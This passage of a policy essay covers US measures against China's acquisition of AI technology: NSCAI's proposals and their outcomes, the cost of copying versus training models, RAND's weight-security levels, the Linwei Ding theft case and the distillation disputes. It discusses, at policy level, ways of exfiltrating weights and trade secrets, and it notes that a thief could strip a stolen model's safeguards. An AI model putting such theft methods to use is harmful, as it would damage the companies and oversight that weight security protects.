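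Chapter 12, *Intellectual Property* (NSCAI, 2021), fits less well with the rest. In it, the commission complained that since 2010 American courts had denied patents to important inventions in AI and biotechnology, and that inventors were therefore keeping their work as trade secrets, which add nothing to public knowledge. The commission wanted the President to order a plan for reforming intellectual property policy, with proposals from the Commerce Secretary.

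Stronger patents would do little to keep AI research from China, though they might encourage investment. To get a patent, an inventor has to explain how the invention works, and the patent office normally publishes the application after 18 months. The owner of a US patent can sue people who use the method in the United States, but anyone in China can read the application. If the company was going to publish the method anyway, the patent gives away nothing more. Patents do not protect a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, so a company has to protect those through secrecy, which the commission wanted inventors to rely on less.

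### Reactions in 2021

Much of the early attention went to other parts of the report. FedScoop's main point was that the Pentagon had to start using AI quickly, and CSET highlighted the immigration proposals.

Inquirer News carried several responses to the section on universities. Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist and commissioner, said a database would allow officials to judge individual cases and avoid a "sledgehammer approach". He said some nervous university presidents, lacking guidance, had kept Chinese nationals off research projects altogether. Tobin Smith of the Association of American Universities welcomed the plan because universities had struggled to assess the risks themselves. Emily Weinstein of CSET pointed out that officials would find it hard to decide which Chinese institutions had military ties. Qiaojing Ella Zheng, who led an association of Chinese American lawyers in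 the San Francisco area, said the measures looked fine on paper but that enforcement always brought problems.

Proposals still combined openness with security in October 2021, when Zwetsloot (2021) listed options for Congress that included both exempting advanced science graduates from the usual green card limits and creating a new research security partnership.

### What became of the proposals by 2026

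| Proposal in March 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Lists of emerging and foundational technologies by the end of 2021 | The Commerce Department missed the date; from 2022 it added technologies a few at a time |
| Mandatory reports of rivals' investments in sensitive technologies | Congress had not required them by the end of 2025 |
| Faster treatment for trusted foreign investors | The Treasury announced a scheme in May 2025 |
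| Joint controls on chip-making equipment | The United States acted in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands in 2023 |
| Certificates and sales reports for AI chips sold to China | The government restricted the chips themselves in October 2022 |
| A research-integrity centre | Congress required a similar body in 2022, and the SECURE programme began in 2024 |
| Registration of talent recruiters as foreign agents | Congress had not required it by the end of 2025 |
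| A public database of risky institutions | Adopted in part: the Defense Department has published a list for the research it funds since 2023 |
| Case-by-case visa review | Proclamation 10043 remains in force |
| Cybersecurity conditions on grants | Adopted in part, through the research security programmes required of large grant recipients |
| Green cards for all foreign science PhDs | The House passed a version in February 2022, but negotiators left it out of the final law |
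| Twice as many employment-based green cards | Congress had not raised the limit by the end of 2025 |

The government adopted more of the commission's plans for restricting China than of its plans for attracting talent. It went further than the commission had advised on chips, limiting sales of the chips themselves as well as the equipment used to make them. Several other groups had also asked for equipment controls, so those controls weren't due to the commission alone. But Matheny later worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, as did Saif Khan, the CSET researcher whose work on chip-making equipment the commission cited.

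Most of the immigration changes needed Congress, but the Biden administration did what it could without a new law. In May 2021 it revived a rule that lets foreign entrepreneurs stay temporarily, and in January 2022 it clarified how scientists could qualify for the visa for people of extraordinary ability. The commission had asked for both. *US Immigration Policy and the Competition with China* (2023), from the immigration think tank NFAP, described the 1990 limit of 140,000 green cards as still in place. In September 2025 President Trump made hiring from abroad harder by imposing a $100,000 charge on many new petitions for the H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. Neufeld (2026) testified to Congress the following March that more than 70 percent of the immigrant founders of top American AI start-ups had first come on student visas.

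The intellectual property plan also made limited progress. Four years after the commission reported, *Protecting Intellectual Property for National Security* (Gupta, Iancu and colleagues, 2025) still recommended that the government make intellectual property part of its national security strategy.

None of the measures in the table required AI companies to protect their trained models from theft. Matheny took up that problem after he left the White House to lead the research organisation RAND. In 2023 he co-wrote an interim RAND report with Nevo, Karpur and colleagues on how to secure model weights.

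## How attention moved from people and ideas to model weights

Between 2018 and 2021, the main US documents on technology transfer agreed that China was acquiring American research but differed about what most needed protection. Most dealt with start-ups, universities or the people who worked in them. NSCAI gave trained models a few lines in March 2021. Within three years, a presidential order had defined model weights and RAND had published a report devoted to protecting them.

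| Document | Asset feared for | Main channel | Evidence offered | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Singh, 2018 | Early technology in start-ups | Minority investment | Investment data and a few company cases | Wider review of foreign investment |
| Hannas and Chang, 2019 | Early knowledge of new methods | Talent programmes, professional associations, company laboratories | Chinese official notices and websites | Better monitoring, and residence for foreign experts |
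| Senate staff, 2019 | Federally funded research | Secret talent contracts | The contracts, and agencies' records | Common disclosure rules |
| JASON, 2019 | The integrity of open research | Hidden jobs and money | Briefings and a few examples | Disclosure, with penalties |
| Zwetsloot and colleagues, 2019 | The researchers themselves | Emigration | Careers of about 2,000 people with AI doctorates | Easier immigration |
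| Wray, 2020 | Trade secrets and personal data | Insiders and hacking | Counts of investigations, and court cases | Vigilance and prosecution |
| NSCAI, 2021 | Chip-making equipment, research, data and trained models | All of the above | Mostly earlier studies | Controls on equipment, disclosure, green cards |
| NCSC, 2021 | AI experts, research and intellectual property | All of the above | No AI cases | Advice to companies and universities |

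### How far the documents were independent

Many of these documents cite one another. Brown and Singh drew on *Chinese Industrial Espionage*, a 2013 book by William Hannas, James Mulvenon and Anna Puglisi. Hannas then co-wrote CSET's 2019 survey, which cites Brown and Singh. The notes to NSCAI's chapter on technology protection cite nearly everyone:

- Brown and Singh, on why export controls work badly for young companies;
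- Hannas and Chang, on China's use of talent programmes to recruit AI experts;
- JASON, on disclosure as the main defence against foreign influence;
- the Senate staff, on the lack of common rules among grant agencies;
- an April 2020 paper by Zwetsloot, on worries about Chinese research ties in Canada, the Netherlands, Britain, Japan and India;
- John Brown of the FBI, on the incentives for talent programme members to send their research to China.

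Seven months later, the NCSC cited the commission in its paper on critical technologies.

Some of the people behind these warnings also had personal ties. Jason Matheny founded CSET and sat on the commission. Puglisi had been the national counterintelligence officer for East Asia before joining CSET, where Hannas also worked. None of this was improper, since few Americans could read Chinese technical policy in the original and the same people were bound to be asked. But someone who counted eight warnings would have counted some of the same evidence several times.

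Citation could also make evidence look stronger than it was. The commission relied on Hannas and Chang when it wrote that China used talent programmes to gain the "high ground" in AI expertise. Hannas and Chang's figures on AI recruits came from a web search they had stopped at 100 names. Successive documents repeated the IP Commission's loss estimate, although it did not measure AI losses specifically.

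Several authors collected their own evidence. Brown and Singh had investment records, the FBI had case files, the Senate staff had signed contracts, and Hannas and Chang had Chinese government notices. These sources have different weaknesses, but all point to a Chinese effort to obtain foreign technology through investment, recruitment and theft. China's published plans describe the investment and recruitment in much the same way. The authors' agreement on these methods is therefore well founded.

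The documents' agreement about how much AI research was lost deserves much less weight, because nobody had an independent measure of it. CSET checked one common claim, that Chinese graduates took their knowledge home, and found it was wrong for people with doctorates. The commission used the corrected figure, so citation spread the correction as well as the weaker claims.

### The arithmetic of copying GPT-3

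The case for guarding weights separately from other research depends on a model being much easier to copy than to train. GPT-3's 175 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fit in a 350-gigabyte file. OpenAI trained the model on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

For every token in training, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the weights. The computation needed for training is therefore about:

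6 × 175 × 10<sup>9</sup> weights × 300 × 10<sup>9</sup> tokens = 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

Training the model would cost about $4.4 million on chips that each performed 30 trillion operations a second and rented for $1.50 an hour. That estimate excludes salaries, failed experiments and the work of preparing the text. A thief could copy the file of weights in about 47 minutes over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second.

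Running the stolen model would still take about two operations per weight for each token. At that rate, the thief could process about 900 billion tokens before using as much computation as it took to train the model. GPT-3 was a general model, unlike the single-purpose systems Flynn had in mind a few months before its release, so the thief could use it for almost any task that involved text.

As companies trained on more text, the computation used in training grew faster than the size of the resulting file of weights. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Meta used about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it. The file is a little over twice the size of GPT-3's, but training took about 120 times as much computation. Meta published these weights, but the same change made closed models more attractive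 to thieves.

### Weights, insights and researchers compared

A foreign laboratory that wanted to catch up with an American one could steal its weights, steal its algorithmic insights or hire someone who worked there, and each would bring different benefits.

| What the laboratory obtains | Immediate use | Help in building successors | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | High, if it has the chips to run the model | Limited: it can adapt the model or use it to help with research, but the file does not explain the training | Until it could have had an equally good model anyway |
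| Algorithmic insights | None until it trains a model | High, if it has chips and skilled engineers | Until others publish, rediscover or improve on the methods |
| A researcher | Low at first | High, including knowledge of what failed | The inside knowledge ages, but the person goes on solving problems |

Stolen weights lose value quickly because training an equally capable model takes less and less computation. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared models' test scores with the computation used to train them and found that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If a stolen model took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, an equally capable one would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> a year later and less than 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two years.

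Estimates vary of how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of capability is falling, and the rate is uncertain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked only at the models that reached each level with the least computation. It found that the computation needed fell by a factor of between 16 and 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. An earlier study of training up to 2023 had found a factor of about three a year. Part of the difference is that the higher estimate includes improvements made after the first stage of training.

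The same figures show why methods are worth stealing. Suppose a laboratory is a year behind in its methods and has enough computing power for a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If it obtained the missing year of improvements, it could train a model that would otherwise have taken about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It could also use the methods for its next model, whereas stolen weights are a single model that does not improve by itself. The example overstates the likely gain, because a thief would rarely get a whole year's improvements at once, and some of them depend on data as well as ideas.

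Ideas also need chips. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli used a simple formula in which the rate of progress in AI software is proportional to:

(research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (computing power for experiments)<sup>0.45</sup>

With this formula, a laboratory that doubled its research staff would progress about 46 percent faster. One with a quarter of its rival's computing power would need about three times as much research labour to keep up. Hiring a few top researchers would be of limited help to such a laboratory, since it could not test all their ideas. But a stolen list of what worked and what failed would be especially valuable to a company short of chips, because the victim would already have run the experiments.

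### Three attempts to protect weights

Official language changed in 2023, after ChatGPT made large language models familiar to the public. In July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased weights. On 30 October President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, in which he directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that trained models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The companies had to state who owned and held the weights and how the weights were protected from theft.

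The order did not set a security standard, so a company could have met the requirement by reporting weak protection. It also included measures to make visas easier to get for foreign AI experts. The Biden administration thus wanted weights protected, but its main aim with researchers was to attract them. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not completed it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

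In RAND's final report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (May 2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues described in much more detail what protection would require. They chose weights because a single file combines the results of the computing, data and methods that went into a model. They identified 38 ways to attack it, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws. They also described five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the strongest states. They judged that no company could yet reach the highest level, which would require new kinds of hardware and help from the government.

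The immediate advice was to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, give fewer people access, and limit the data that programs using the weights can send out. The last measure works because the weights file is so large. If a company capped outgoing data from the machines holding GPT-3 at one megabyte a second, a thief would need about four days to extract the weights, and security staff would have that long to notice.

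Some companies voluntarily took up RAND's ideas. Google DeepMind based the security levels in its safety framework on RAND's. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls for its Claude Opus 4 model, including limits on outgoing data, mainly to stop attackers other than states. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic later postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve the security of its weights. The article, by a critic of the company, points out that outsiders cannot check the original date or judge when the work is finished. However, Anthropic's stock market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

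The third attempt was the export rule of January 2025, which the Commerce Department abandoned in May that year. Export licences do not prevent theft, but the rule also set security conditions for companies that stored controlled weights in data centres abroad. These conditions would have addressed some of RAND's concerns in law. With the rule gone, the clearest American legal requirement was California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, which makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft. It again applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

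Training computation is becoming a poor guide to which weights a thief would want. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some of them were among the most capable models in the world at the time. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the rate given by Epoch AI, a capability that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations when Biden signed his order would have taken about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> three years later, not much more than GPT-3 used. According to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been recommending a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June.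 Even that figure would need regular revision.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-documented theft of AI secrets in these years involved information about computing systems rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the supercomputers that train its models. He began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Prosecutors had counted more than 1,000 files by the time of his second indictment, in 2025. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files described Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together on one model.

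All this was know-how for building and running the machines, which would have stayed useful after any particular Google model was out of date. It was also easy to copy without being noticed. According to the indictment, Ding pasted material into a note-taking program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDF files. Limits on large outgoing transfers would not have caught that. ITIF's review of economic espionage describes an even simpler method, used by a Coca-Cola chemist who photographed a computer screen to get around the company's security. Photographing GPT-3's weights would take 35 million pictures at 5,000 numbers per screen, but a description of a training method might fit in a dozen.

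Ding's plans closely matched the early warnings about people. Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offered to make him chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document that mentioned his experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He also applied to a Chinese government talent programme. Google did not know about either company. Prosecutors said that while he was in China, an intern used his identity card to make it seem that he was at the office.

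In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The prosecution had not proved that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding applied to the talent programme months after the last upload the judge considered. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison.

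In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to the theft (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The case shows that an insider could take valuable AI methods from one of the best-defended companies in the world. It is much weaker evidence that the Chinese state directed the theft, or that anyone in China built a working system from the files.

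China's recruitment schemes have also turned towards people like Ding. ITIF describes a successor to the Thousand Talents Program that, according to its application guide, seeks senior technical staff and managers from internationally known companies. This makes sense for AI, since companies now hold much of the unpublished knowledge.

### The disputes over distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, lets a company gain from a rival's model without taking its weights or hiring its staff. If the answers include worked reasoning, the new model can learn to solve problems the same way. The new model imitates some of the rival model's abilities, but the company still needs a capable model to start from.

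The method became a political issue in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. DeepSeek later said it had not deliberately trained R1 on those outputs, although the web pages used for an earlier stage of training contained some text written by AI. OpenAI did not publish enough evidence for outsiders to settle the question. DeepSeek's mostly home-grown staff had also published methods of their own, which American laboratories studied closely.

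In February 2026 Anthropic made a more detailed accusation, that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for most of the exchanges. Anthropic had good evidence of large-scale collection because it could see the accounts and the questions, but it couldn't tell how much the answers improved the other companies' models.

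If each exchange had roughly 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3, the basis for R1. That is too little to replace general training, but it could matter a good deal in the later stages, when developers use relatively small sets of high-quality examples to teach a model to write code or carry out long tasks.

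The legal position is less clear than in Ding's case. A customer who violates the terms of use breaks a contract, but the answers a company sells to the public are not obviously its trade secrets. Distillation is also an ordinary research technique, and DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models, which it gave away. A company cannot prevent distillation by guarding its weights, because it has to show answers to its customers. It can look for suspicious accounts, limit the number of questions per account, or hide the model's reasoning, but these measures make the service somewhat worse for honest users.

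ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated that Chinese laboratories were six to seven months behind American ones in 2026 and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. The article uses the term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves effort by staying close behind the leader. The estimate covers distillation as well as efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, training material bought from the same suppliers, stolen secrets, blog posts and conversation at parties. This range is nearly as broad as Hannas and Chang's 2019 list of channels, and it is similarly difficult to work out how much each one contributed.

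### Why laboratories began to hide their methods

In 2018 leading laboratories published most of what they learned. By 2026 they were treating even general facts about their training as secrets. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of how well its models predict text. He wrote that the decision to publish "took some consideration" because the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood. The figures did not show how OpenAI had achieved the results.

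A stronger example comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving others a roadmap, but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

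Anthropic evidently thought that a description of its methods could help a rival, even without the model weights. A company has commercial reasons to exaggerate the value of its secrets, and secrecy also protects it from criticism. But Anthropic had invited METR partly to show outsiders what was happening, and hiding the main evidence worked against that aim.

Kaplan wrote in an article that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. He compared how well each model predicted text after its first stage of training with its score on an index of general ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives the figures for OpenAI's models; a lower error means better prediction.

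| OpenAI model | Prediction error after first stage | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predicted text almost equally well, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was the best at prediction and still scored below o1. The difference in scores came mainly from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems. Someone who stole GPT-4o's weights in 2024 would have had a starting point much like o1's but would not have known how to turn it into o1.

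These figures reflect both ideas and resources, because reinforcement learning also needs chips, suitable problems and reliable ways to mark the answers. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to discover better methods. But the evidence shows that two companies with similar base models could get very different results, depending on what they knew about the later stages.

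Someone can steal such knowledge without stealing the weights. A microphone hidden in a meeting room could record executives discussing which training methods had worked and what the company would try next. Internal messages may contain the same sort of information. If an intruder read only those messages, the company could truthfully say that its weights were safe, even though it had lost valuable information.

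### The case for putting weights first

The urgent argument for protecting weights is that a thief can use them to do harm immediately. A government that stole a model skilled at finding software flaws could start using it that day. It could also remove the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests, and the owner could not cut off the government's access as it could a customer's. Stolen methods give the victim more warning, since the thief still needs time and thousands of chips to train a model.

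As AI does more of the research, stolen weights also become more useful for building successor models, because the laboratory that stole them can use the model to write code and run experiments. According to the METR assessment, Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because of AI, although AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. If it could, a laboratory that stole a model would also gain most of the ability to build the next one.

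Weights are also easier to defend than ideas. They are large, they need to be on only a few systems, and most employees can do their jobs without copying them. A company has to let its researchers know its methods, and it cannot make them forget those methods when they leave.

### The case for putting methods first

The opposing argument is that models quickly become outdated, so stealing better methods would help a laboratory for longer. If Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, as ChinaTalk estimated, a stolen model would be about level with their own work after half a year, and a thief would need to steal again. Better methods would improve every model the laboratory trained until its rivals made the same discoveries. The transformer is an extreme example of a better idea that changed the whole field. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Computing Power and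 the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that its inventors used about as much data and computing power as researchers already had.

A thief also needs chips to benefit from weights. Running one copy for a small team of hackers would require little hardware by a large company's standards, but serving millions of customers or running thousands of research agents at once would require a great deal. Sastry and colleagues argued that governments can control chips much more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, because chips are physical and come from few suppliers, while the others can be copied endlessly. On that view, limits on chips reduce the value of both stolen weights and stolen methods.

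Some proposals now consider the theft of algorithms and models together, rather than assuming only one matters. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argued that slowing American AI development would also slow China's, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. The argument depends on how much Chinese progress comes from following American work, which is uncertain.

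Whether model weights or unpublished research is more useful to steal depends on the thief. An intelligence service that wants a powerful hacking tool this month would gain more from the weights. A company with plenty of chips and capable engineers would probably gain more, over several years, from a steady supply of unpublished methods. For a company with good engineers but few chips, the weights would avoid the cost of training, and a record of failed experiments would save computing power on the next model. American laboratories therefore have reason to limit access to both, but they can restrict the weights much more tightly without stopping their own researchers from working.
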